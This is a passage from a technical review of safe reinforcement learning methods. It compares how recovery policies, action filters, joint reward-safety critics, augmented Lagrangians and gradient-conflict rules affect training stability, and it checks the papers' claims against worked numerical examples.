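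*Recovery RL*'s training curves also varied widely. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to an environment that keeps changing for the task policy, and they froze the safety components of their own method, DEA-RRL, to avoid it. This is a plausible case of harmful coupling, but the effect of freezing is unknown because DEA-RRL also uses a different critic target and a different offline training method, and none of their experiments kept updating its safety components online.

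### Gaps in the safety policy's training

A frozen recovery policy can still fail in states that were rare during its training. Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025), in *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, trained a safety policy in simulation, froze it, and then trained a second policy to reach goals. They used a drone and a cart that balances a pole, two systems that fail if the controller does nothing.

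The worst runs had 27 mistakes in 500,000 steps with the cart and 7 in a million steps with the drone, and some runs had none. The cart reached about 70% of its goals, compared with 98% for a method that ignored safety. The number of mistakes it made depended heavily on pre-training, as one safety policy led to none in three runs, while another led to more than 25. The safety policy took over before every one of the cart's mistakes, but too late. In a typical case, its critics disagreed strongly beforehand, which suggests too little training in those states. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues suggest fine-tuning the safety policy during exploration, but that would restore the dependence that freezing removes.

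The safety policy also affects the data the goal policy learns from. At first the safety policy has to intervene often, so most of the stored actions are its own. The goal policy's critic has little data on the actions the goal policy prefers, and may overestimate their value. The researchers therefore used a larger ensemble of critics and took the lowest estimate.

During pre-training, their safety policy learned from two kinds of critic, one for returning to a desirable state and one for the worst future violation. An adjustable multiplier between them made training too unstable, so the researchers used a fixed weight. The policy and the critics depended on each other in both cases, which suggests that the changing multiplier caused the instability. However, the researchers mention the instability only briefly and give no measurements.

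*SEVI* (2026) uses a separate recovery policy on real robots. The recovery policy learns from demonstrations in which a person steers the robot away from failure. In the experiments, every method uses the same task learner, and every variant with a recovery policy uses the same recovery policy. Differences between those variants therefore come from the safety critic and the rule for switching policies.

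### A guardian that enforces given rules

RLPD-GX, the method in *Provably Safe Offline-to-Online RL* (Cai, Zhang and Wang, 2026), uses a given rule instead of a learned safety critic to determine which actions are allowed in each state. A learner proposes actions to maximize reward, and a module called the guardian replaces each forbidden action with the nearest allowed one.

The policy doesn't affect the guardian, and there is no cost critic or multiplier. The guardian changes the reward critic's data, because the program stores the executed action, and the critic's targets, which include only allowed next actions. The critic therefore avoids the mistake in the earlier two-branch example, where it credited a state with reward that required a forbidden action.

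An earlier version of the paper, *Guardian* by Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), proves that exact updates with these restricted targets converge to a single solution. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, with at least one allowed action in every state. It is essentially the standard result for value iteration with some actions removed, and it doesn't cover neural network training.

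On 26 Atari games, where a score of 1 matches a human player, RLPD-GX averaged 3.02 and RLPD, the method it builds on, averaged 2.07. In Seaquest, the critic's errors also settled faster and more steadily than with a Lagrangian method. But the guardian receives the safety rule in advance, so this comparison doesn't show that separating a learned safety critic would work equally well. The scores also vary between experiments without explanation. The full method scored 7,245 in Seaquest in one comparison and 3,062 in another.

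The ablations show how much the critic's targets matter.

| Version | Amidar | Breakout | Qbert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 286 | 562 | 17,464 |
| Guardian with ordinary targets | 193 | 416 | 13,478 |
| No guardian | 172 | 434 | 13,867 |

Correcting the executed actions without changing the critic's targets gave little or no improvement over having no guardian. Most of the benefit came from matching those targets to the actions the agent would actually take.

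### Scaling actions down

Dawood, Siddiquie and colleagues (2025), in *Constraint-Aware Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Action Scaling*, use a learned regulator instead of a given rule. This network multiplies each component of the proposed action by a factor ρ between 0 and 1. For a single component, it minimizes

β Qᶜ(s, ρa) − w log ρ,

where β and w are fixed weights. The first term reduces predicted cost, and the second keeps ρ from falling to zero. If predicted cost were proportional to ρ and equal to q at full strength, the best factor would be w/(βq), capped at 1. With the paper's preferred β of 10 and w of 0.0015, a q of 0.0003 would halve the action and a q of 0.003 would cut it to 5%. A small overestimate of cost can therefore suppress a safe action.

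Dawood and colleagues describe reward and safety as decoupled because the policy's loss contains only reward, the regulator's loss contains only cost, and neither network receives gradients through the other. The method also has no adjustable multiplier. But most of the coupling remains, because all of the networks train at the same time and both critics evaluate the executed action, which depends on the policy and the regulator. The regulator also depends on the cost critic, so an error in the cost critic can change the scaling factor, which changes the next action and both critics' targets.

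The regulator still worked well in simulated walking and running tasks with three seeds. In Walker2d, PPO with a PID multiplier accumulated 126 times as much cost during training as the regulator's TD3 version. Results against other methods were less one-sided. In the same task, the regulator's SAC version had about twice the cost of Safety Editor, which trains a second policy to rewrite unsafe actions.

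These tasks limit speed, so a weaker action is usually safer. Scaling down the action would be dangerous for a car that has to brake hard, or for the cart and drone that fail when the controller does nothing. Dawood and colleagues leave to future work safety constraints that don't depend on the size of the action.

### What the reward critic learns about a filter

A filter that changes actions also complicates reward learning, because the executed action can differ from the proposed one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, March 2026) compares two ways of handling this for filters that choose the nearest safe action.

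One approach treats the safety filter as part of the environment. The critic estimates the value of the proposed action and learns the filter's effect from data. DEA-RRL does this with its recovery policy by storing the proposed action with the outcome of the executed one. The other approach treats the filter as the last layer of the policy. The critic evaluates only executed actions, and the policy update differentiates through the filter, calculating how a small change in the proposed action would change the executed one.

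Markgraf and colleagues prove that both approaches have the same best achievable return. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh et al., 2025) proves that if the filter is permissive enough, an optimal policy for the filtered environment, run through the same filter, earns as much reward in the long run as the best safe policy. Neither result guarantees that training will find an optimal policy.

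Suppose a filter limits acceleration to 2, the best acceleration is 1, and the policy proposes 5. The vehicle accelerates at 2, as it would if the policy proposed 4 or 8. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing. If the filter is part of the environment, an accurate critic gives all these proposals the same value, so the policy's gradient is zero. If the policy update differentiates through the filter, the critic's value is higher for accelerations just below 2, but the policy's gradient is still zero because a small change to the proposal doesn't change the executed action. When an action has several components, only the part of the gradient perpendicular to the safety boundary disappears.

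The problem is often milder when the filter is treated as part of the environment, because a learned critic is rarely perfectly flat and its gradient may still help improve the policy. Differentiating through the filter always removes that part of the gradient, however inaccurate the critic is.

RLPD-GX partly follows each approach. It stores executed actions, but its policy update uses the critic's values for unfiltered proposals. If the critic overestimates a forbidden action, the policy may keep proposing it and the guardian will keep replacing it, so no new experience corrects the estimate. Its pessimistic ensemble of critics makes such overestimates less likely.

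The usual remedy for aliasing is to penalise the distance between the proposed and the executed action. Suppose the safe range ends at 2, so the filter replaces proposals of 4 and 5 with 2. If the penalty is half the squared distance, it is 4.5 for a proposal of 5 and 2 for a proposal of 4, which pushes the policy towards the safe range. If the filter is part of the environment, the designer can subtract the penalty from the reward. If the policy update differentiates through the filter, the designer can add the penalty to the policy's loss, but this moves the proposal only as far as the boundary. Markgraf and colleagues therefore propose another critic, which predicts future penalties and can move the policy further inside the safe range. That critic also has to track the changing policy, so training has one more component that depends on the policy.

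They tested both approaches on a pendulum, a quadrotor, a navigation task and a building's energy system, with seven training runs per setting. For TD3, which learns a value for each action, treating the filter as part of the environment worked clearly better in three of four tasks. Several runs that differentiated through the filter failed to converge. With the remedies, at least one version that differentiated through the filter matched or beat the penalized alternative in every task, but it took 3 to 12 times as much computing time. These comparisons use the best of four penalty weights for each method. For A2C, which learns only state values, the two approaches produce identical updates.

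The filters in these experiments used safe sets fixed in advance, with no cost critic or multiplier, so feedback between a safety critic and the policy can't have caused the failed runs. Markgraf and colleagues attribute the failures to the missing gradients, which is consistent with the improvement from the remedies.

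## Joint training that stays stable

Papers on several recent methods report smooth training even though the policy and the critics remain coupled, which suggests that coupling alone does not make training unstable. Each method changes something other than the coupling.

### One Bellman update for reward and safety

*A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, from October 2026, makes the coupling tighter than usual by putting the safety critic's output inside the reward critic's target. It uses a safety margin g(s) = −K h(s), which is positive in acceptable states. The margin scale K sets the size of this margin relative to the reward. A safety critic S(s, a) estimates the current policy's discounted safety value, as defined earlier but for this margin, so a positive value now means that the path is safe. A joint critic Q then combines safety with reward:

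Q(s, a) = (1 − γ) min{ r(s, a), g(s) } + γ min{ r(s, a) + Q(s′, a′), S(s, a) }

Here a′ is the action the policy takes in the next state, which is the one with the highest Q. The full version adds an adversary that tries to disturb the system.

When g and S are large, both minima equal their reward terms, so the target is the ordinary r + γQ(s′, a′). When an action leads to a violation, S is negative, which makes Q negative too. Rewards are never negative in this setting, so a safe action has a higher Q. In the earlier two-branch example, the unsafe reward of 10 therefore doesn't raise the value of state X, and the policy correctly chooses B.

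The safety critic evaluates the policy, the policy follows from Q, and Q's target contains the safety critic's estimate. Each critic's update is a contraction when the other critic is held fixed, but that doesn't make the joint update a contraction. Suppose two actions have joint values of 10.0 and 10.1, and the policy's safety value is 40 after one and 12 after the other. An error of 0.2 in Q can change which action the policy chooses, which changes the value the safety critic has to learn by 28.

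To stabilize training, the paper uses timescale separation, in which the safety critic learns faster than the joint critic. For a finite table of states and actions, it proves that the learned values converge to those of the best safe policy. The proof assumes that the estimates stay bounded and that training comes close to a value function whose policy is already safe.

### How large the margin has to be

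If K is too small, the safety term limits the joint value even for safe actions. Suppose one safe action has a return of 60 and an unscaled safety value of 0.5, and another has a return of 90 and a safety value of 0.1. With K = 100, the safety terms limit their joint values to about 50 and 10, so the policy picks the less rewarding action. With K = 1,000, the limits are about 500 and 100, which are above the actions' returns, so the policy picks the more rewarding one.

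The theorem requires K to be at least

(2 − γ) R / ((1 − γ) δ),

where R is the largest reward per step and δ is the smallest unscaled safety value that the safe policies reach. With γ = 0.99, R = 1 and δ = 0.1, K has to be at least 1,010. If the policies come closer to the boundary and δ is 0.01, the requirement is 10,100. If δ is zero, no finite K satisfies the theorem.

The paper illustrates this with an experiment that uses no neural networks. A point mass has to stay between −1 and 1 while the reward draws it towards 1.2. The paper solved this problem exactly on a grid of 60,379 states and compared the joint critic with two separately computed critics.

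| Method | Average return lost compared with the best safe policy |
|---|---|
| Separate critics, most rewarding action among the safe ones | 0.30 |
| Separate critics, safest action whenever the preferred one is unsafe | 0.45 |
| Joint critic, K = 1,000 | 5.61 |
| Joint critic, K = 5,000 | 1.11 |
| Joint critic, K = 10,000 | 0.54 |
| Joint critic, K = 20,000 | 0 |

No method violated the constraint. Separate critics lost some reward because their reward values did not account for the constraint, the same flaw as in FISOR. The joint critic avoided this loss only when K was very large. With a smaller K, it did worse than the separate critics.

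### JointSAC's results

JointSAC is the neural network version. It simultaneously trains both critics, the policy and an adversary that pushes on the robot's body. The safety critic's learning rate is 1 × 10⁻³, the joint critic's is 5 × 10⁻⁴ and the policy's is 1 × 10⁻⁴. The safety critic's rate is only twice the joint critic's, whereas the theorem requires that ratio to grow without limit.

The paper tested JointSAC in 11 environments with five seeds and 300 test episodes per seed. The table shows average reward and cost in four of those environments. The safety filter in the comparison learns its safety critic separately from the task.

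| Task | JointSAC | Safety filter | PPO-Lagrangian | SAC-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,267, 0.03 | 1,170, 0.00 | 1,074, 0.97 | 755, 0.40 |
| Walker2d | 2,870, 0.00 | 973, 0.00 | 3,963, 0.25 | 701, 0.27 |
| HalfCheetah with a speed limit (v0) | 1,783, 0.00 | 986, 0.01 | 2,214, 152.87 | 2,256, 0.15 |
| Walker2d with a speed limit (v1) | 2,057, 0.02 | 576, 0.21 | 1,178, 1.52 | 433, 0.60 |

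JointSAC's average cost did not exceed 0.03 in any environment, and its training curves were smooth. PPO-Lagrangian's average cost on HalfCheetah was 152.87, with a standard deviation of 341 across seeds, which is consistent with one very unsafe run among five nearly safe ones.

These results show that tightly coupled networks can train steadily, but the selection of runs favours stability. The paper used five seeds on which earlier work had reported stable training, and for each environment it chose the largest K that caused no violations or instability. The Lagrangian methods also had a cost limit of zero. Kanwar, Wagner and Ong (2026) point out in *SB-TRPO* that the multiplier can then only grow, because the cost can never fall below zero.

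The paper also varied K from 200 to 2,000 in four environments. Reward generally rose with K and cost changed little, but training in Walker2d became unstable when K was too large. This is likely because K also multiplies the safety critic's errors. An error of 0.01 in the unscaled value shifts the scaled value by 2 when K is 200 and by 20 when K is 2,000. The couplings were the same at every K, so their strength or the scale of the targets must matter, but the experiment can't separate these two effects. The paper also doesn't report a run in which the two critics learn at the same speed, so it is unclear how much of JointSAC's stability comes from timescale separation.

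### Reshaping the Lagrangian

Cheng and colleagues, who blame both coupling and the nonconvex Lagrangian, link the two through the shape of the policy. In theory, the policy should choose each action with a probability proportional to exp(−L/β), where

L = −Qʳ + λ(Qᶜ − d)

and β sets how random the policy is. Most algorithms approximate this distribution with a Gaussian, which has a single peak. Early errors in the cost critic can pull the peak into a poor region, and it may never get out. The multiplier then learns from the estimated cost of that poor policy, and its swings change L and move the policy again.

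Their method, augmented Lagrangian-guided diffusion (ALGD), appeared in February 2026. It replaces the Gaussian with a diffusion policy, as in FISOR, but here each denoising step moves the action towards lower L. Cheng and colleagues found that this alone doesn't help, because the steps follow the slopes of L, and these are irregular while the critics are inaccurate. ALGD therefore uses an augmented Lagrangian:

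L_A = −Qʳ + ( max{0, λ + ρ(Qᶜ − d)}² − λ² ) / 2ρ

Near the cost limit, this adds curvature of ρ times the squared slope of the cost. Suppose L has a curvature of −3 at the limit, so an action there sits on top of a hill and a small error determines which way it rolls. If the cost changes by 2 per unit of action and ρ is 1, the term adds a curvature of 4, which brings the total to +1 and turns the hill into a valley. It adds no curvature in directions where the cost doesn't change, so any hills there remain.

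Cheng and colleagues also state that the new term leaves the policy's distribution unchanged at the optimal multiplier. By their formula, this is exactly true only for actions at the cost limit. For example, with λ = 1 and ρ = 1, an action whose cost is 1 above the limit has a penalty of 1.5 instead of 1, so the policy chooses it less often.

The most informative experiment compared diffusion policies of the same kind trained with the standard and augmented Lagrangians. With the standard Lagrangian, the multiplier kept oscillating and the policy repeatedly violated the constraint. The augmented Lagrangian made the policy safe much sooner, and the multiplier settled at zero. Both versions have the same dependencies between critics, policy and multiplier, so removing coupling can't explain the difference.

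The result fits the explanation based on curvature, but the quadratic penalty also damps the loop between policy and multiplier. Repeating the comparison with a fixed multiplier would separate the two effects. An augmented Lagrangian did not consistently improve SAC, which has a Gaussian policy, so damping alone was apparently not enough there. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that ALGD's coupled training has no convergence guarantee.

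### When reward and cost gradients conflict

Reward and safety also interact because a single policy network serves both. An update that earns more reward in one state can make the policy less safe in another, because the policy uses the same weights in both states. This coupling would remain even if the critics were exact.

Gu, Sel and colleagues (2024), in *Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, say the reward and safety gradients conflict when the angle between them is more than 90 degrees. For example, in a policy with two weights, reward might rise fastest in the direction (3, 0) and cost might fall fastest in the direction (−1, 1). The dot product is −3, so the gradients conflict. A small step along their average, (1, 0.5), raises both reward and cost.

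Gu and colleagues remedy this by removing from each gradient the part that opposes the other. The reward gradient becomes (1.5, 1.5) and the cost gradient becomes (0, 1), so neither affects the other's objective. Their average, (0.75, 1.25), improves both reward and cost. The table compares several rules for steps no longer than 1, assuming that reward and cost change linearly.

| Rule | Step | Change in reward | Change in cost |
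|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | (1, 0) | +3.00 | +1.00 |
| Plain average | (0.89, 0.45) | +2.68 | +0.45 |
| Average after removing the conflict | (0.51, 0.86) | +1.54 | −0.34 |
| Safety bias of 0.75 | (−0.46, 0.60) | −1.37 | −1.06 |
| Cost only | (−0.71, 0.71) | −2.12 | −1.41 |

Gu and colleagues' method, PCRPO, uses this average only when the cost is near the limit. It extends CRPO, which follows the reward gradient while the cost is within the limit and the cost gradient otherwise. CRPO can therefore switch back and forth between the two gradients at the limit. With a limit of 50 and a band of 20 on either side, PCRPO would follow only the reward gradient when the cost is below 30, only the cost gradient when it is above 70, and this average in between.

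PCRPO has no multiplier, but it still trains reward and cost critics on the changing policy. It balanced reward and cost better than CRPO in simulated walking and standing-up tasks. The two methods differ in both their switching rule and their gradients, so the comparison can't separate the effects of these changes. Gu and colleagues also tested another way of removing gradient conflict, which did worse. That test doesn't show how PCRPO would perform with plain averaging throughout the band.

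### A fixed share of the possible cost reduction

Kanwar and colleagues designed safety-biased trust region policy optimization (SB-TRPO) for tasks where any violation is unacceptable. A trust region limits how much the policy's action probabilities can change in one update. Within this region, SB-TRPO finds the step that raises reward most and the step that lowers cost most, then mixes them so that the predicted cost reduction is at least 75% of the largest possible.

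In the two-weight example, this lowers the reward by 1.37. The best step with the same cost reduction would lower it by only about 0.19. Kanwar and colleagues avoid computing that step because the calculation is often numerically fragile for large networks. When the cost-reducing step doesn't lower the reward, a small enough SB-TRPO step doesn't lower it either.

SB-TRPO balanced reward and safety better than 11 other methods on eight of the hardest Safety Gymnasium tasks, tested with five seeds. It completed 99% of episodes without a violation in CarCircle, but only 47% in PointButton. CPO completed 76% without a violation in PointButton, but its reward was negative. In CarCircle, CPO's updates were mostly at right angles to the reward gradient or pointed away from it, which helps explain why it learned little of the task.

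SB-TRPO's main version has no critics and calculates its gradients from complete episodes, so it is not a case of coupled critics. Kanwar and colleagues also tested a version with critics, in one of the few experiments that add critics while keeping the rest of the method the same. With critics, reward in PointButton rose from 1.9 to 5.0 and cost from 15 to 36. In PointGoal, reward rose from 2.4 to 5.0 and cost from 18 to 25.

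The critics made the policy more rewarding but less safe. Kanwar and colleagues attribute this to the reward critic being fairly accurate while the cost critic learned too little from rare violations. If so, the result can be explained without a feedback loop. Removing the critics from CPO and from a related method, C-TRPO, had no clear effect, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that learned critics generally destabilize training.

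### Small steps with an adaptive penalty

*Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the critics and an adjustable multiplier. Its method, FCPO, adds a penalty only when the cost exceeds its limit, equal to σ times the excess. If σ is at least as large as the optimal multiplier, the penalized problem has the same solution as the constrained one. For a task with an optimal multiplier of 4, σ could be 5 or 40 in theory.

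FCPO splits each update into three smaller problems, one each for the policy, the slack in the constraint and the multiplier. The policy then maximizes a weighted mix of reward and cost, where the weight on cost behaves much like a PID multiplier. FCPO also stops updating the policy on a batch of data once the policy has moved too far from the one that collected the batch, which limits how outdated the critics can become.

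Across five training runs, FCPO's curves were smoother and varied less than those of four other methods, including PID Lagrangian training. Changing σ from 5 to 40 made little difference. In Swimmer, for example, reward stayed between 125 and 127 and cost between 23.7 and 24.8, just under the limit of 25.

In a separate test, FCPO met the limit in six of eight tasks and exceeded it in both goal-reaching tasks. This test used one trained network per method and ten evaluation seeds, so the standard deviations don't measure variation between training runs. FCPO's steadier training is more evidence that coupled networks can work when the policy moves slowly and the multiplier is well damped. P3O, the closest comparison, uses the same kind of penalty and earned less reward, but it lacks both the trust region and the three-part update, so the experiments don't show which of the two matters.

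### Sharing an encoder between the critics

Designers can also couple the critics to each other directly. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration*, do this on purpose in a program that switches power lines to prevent overloads. An encoder, a network that turns the state of the grid into a list of features, feeds both critics and the policy. It trains on the joint loss

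reward critic's error + λ_c × safety critic's error.

Zhang and colleagues argue that training shared features on both critics' errors makes them useful for predicting both reward and danger. But a change to a feature that reduces one critic's error can increase the other's. Suppose a feature has a value of 1. The reward critic multiplies it by 10 and has a target of 12, while the safety critic multiplies it by 0.5 and has a target of 0.4. Increasing the feature slightly would improve the reward prediction but worsen the safety prediction. With squared errors, the reward critic's gradient on the feature is 400 times as large as the safety critic's. If λ_c, the weight on the safety critic's error, is below 400, the feature grows and the safety prediction gets worse until the safety critic adjusts its own weights. The policy also takes these features as input, so its behaviour can change even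 when its own weights stay the same.

The full system earned more reward and had a lower safety cost than several alternatives on two simulated grids. These scores don't measure the effect of sharing alone, because the system also uses a large language model to propose better actions for steps that earned little reward.

The published settings also appear to disable the safety penalty. The penalty applies only if the safety critic's estimate exceeds 1, but the critic's output is always below 1. The same threshold controls λ_c, so λ_c keeps its starting value. If λ_c starts at zero, the safety critic doesn't learn. If it starts above zero, the safety critic can influence the policy only through the shared encoder.
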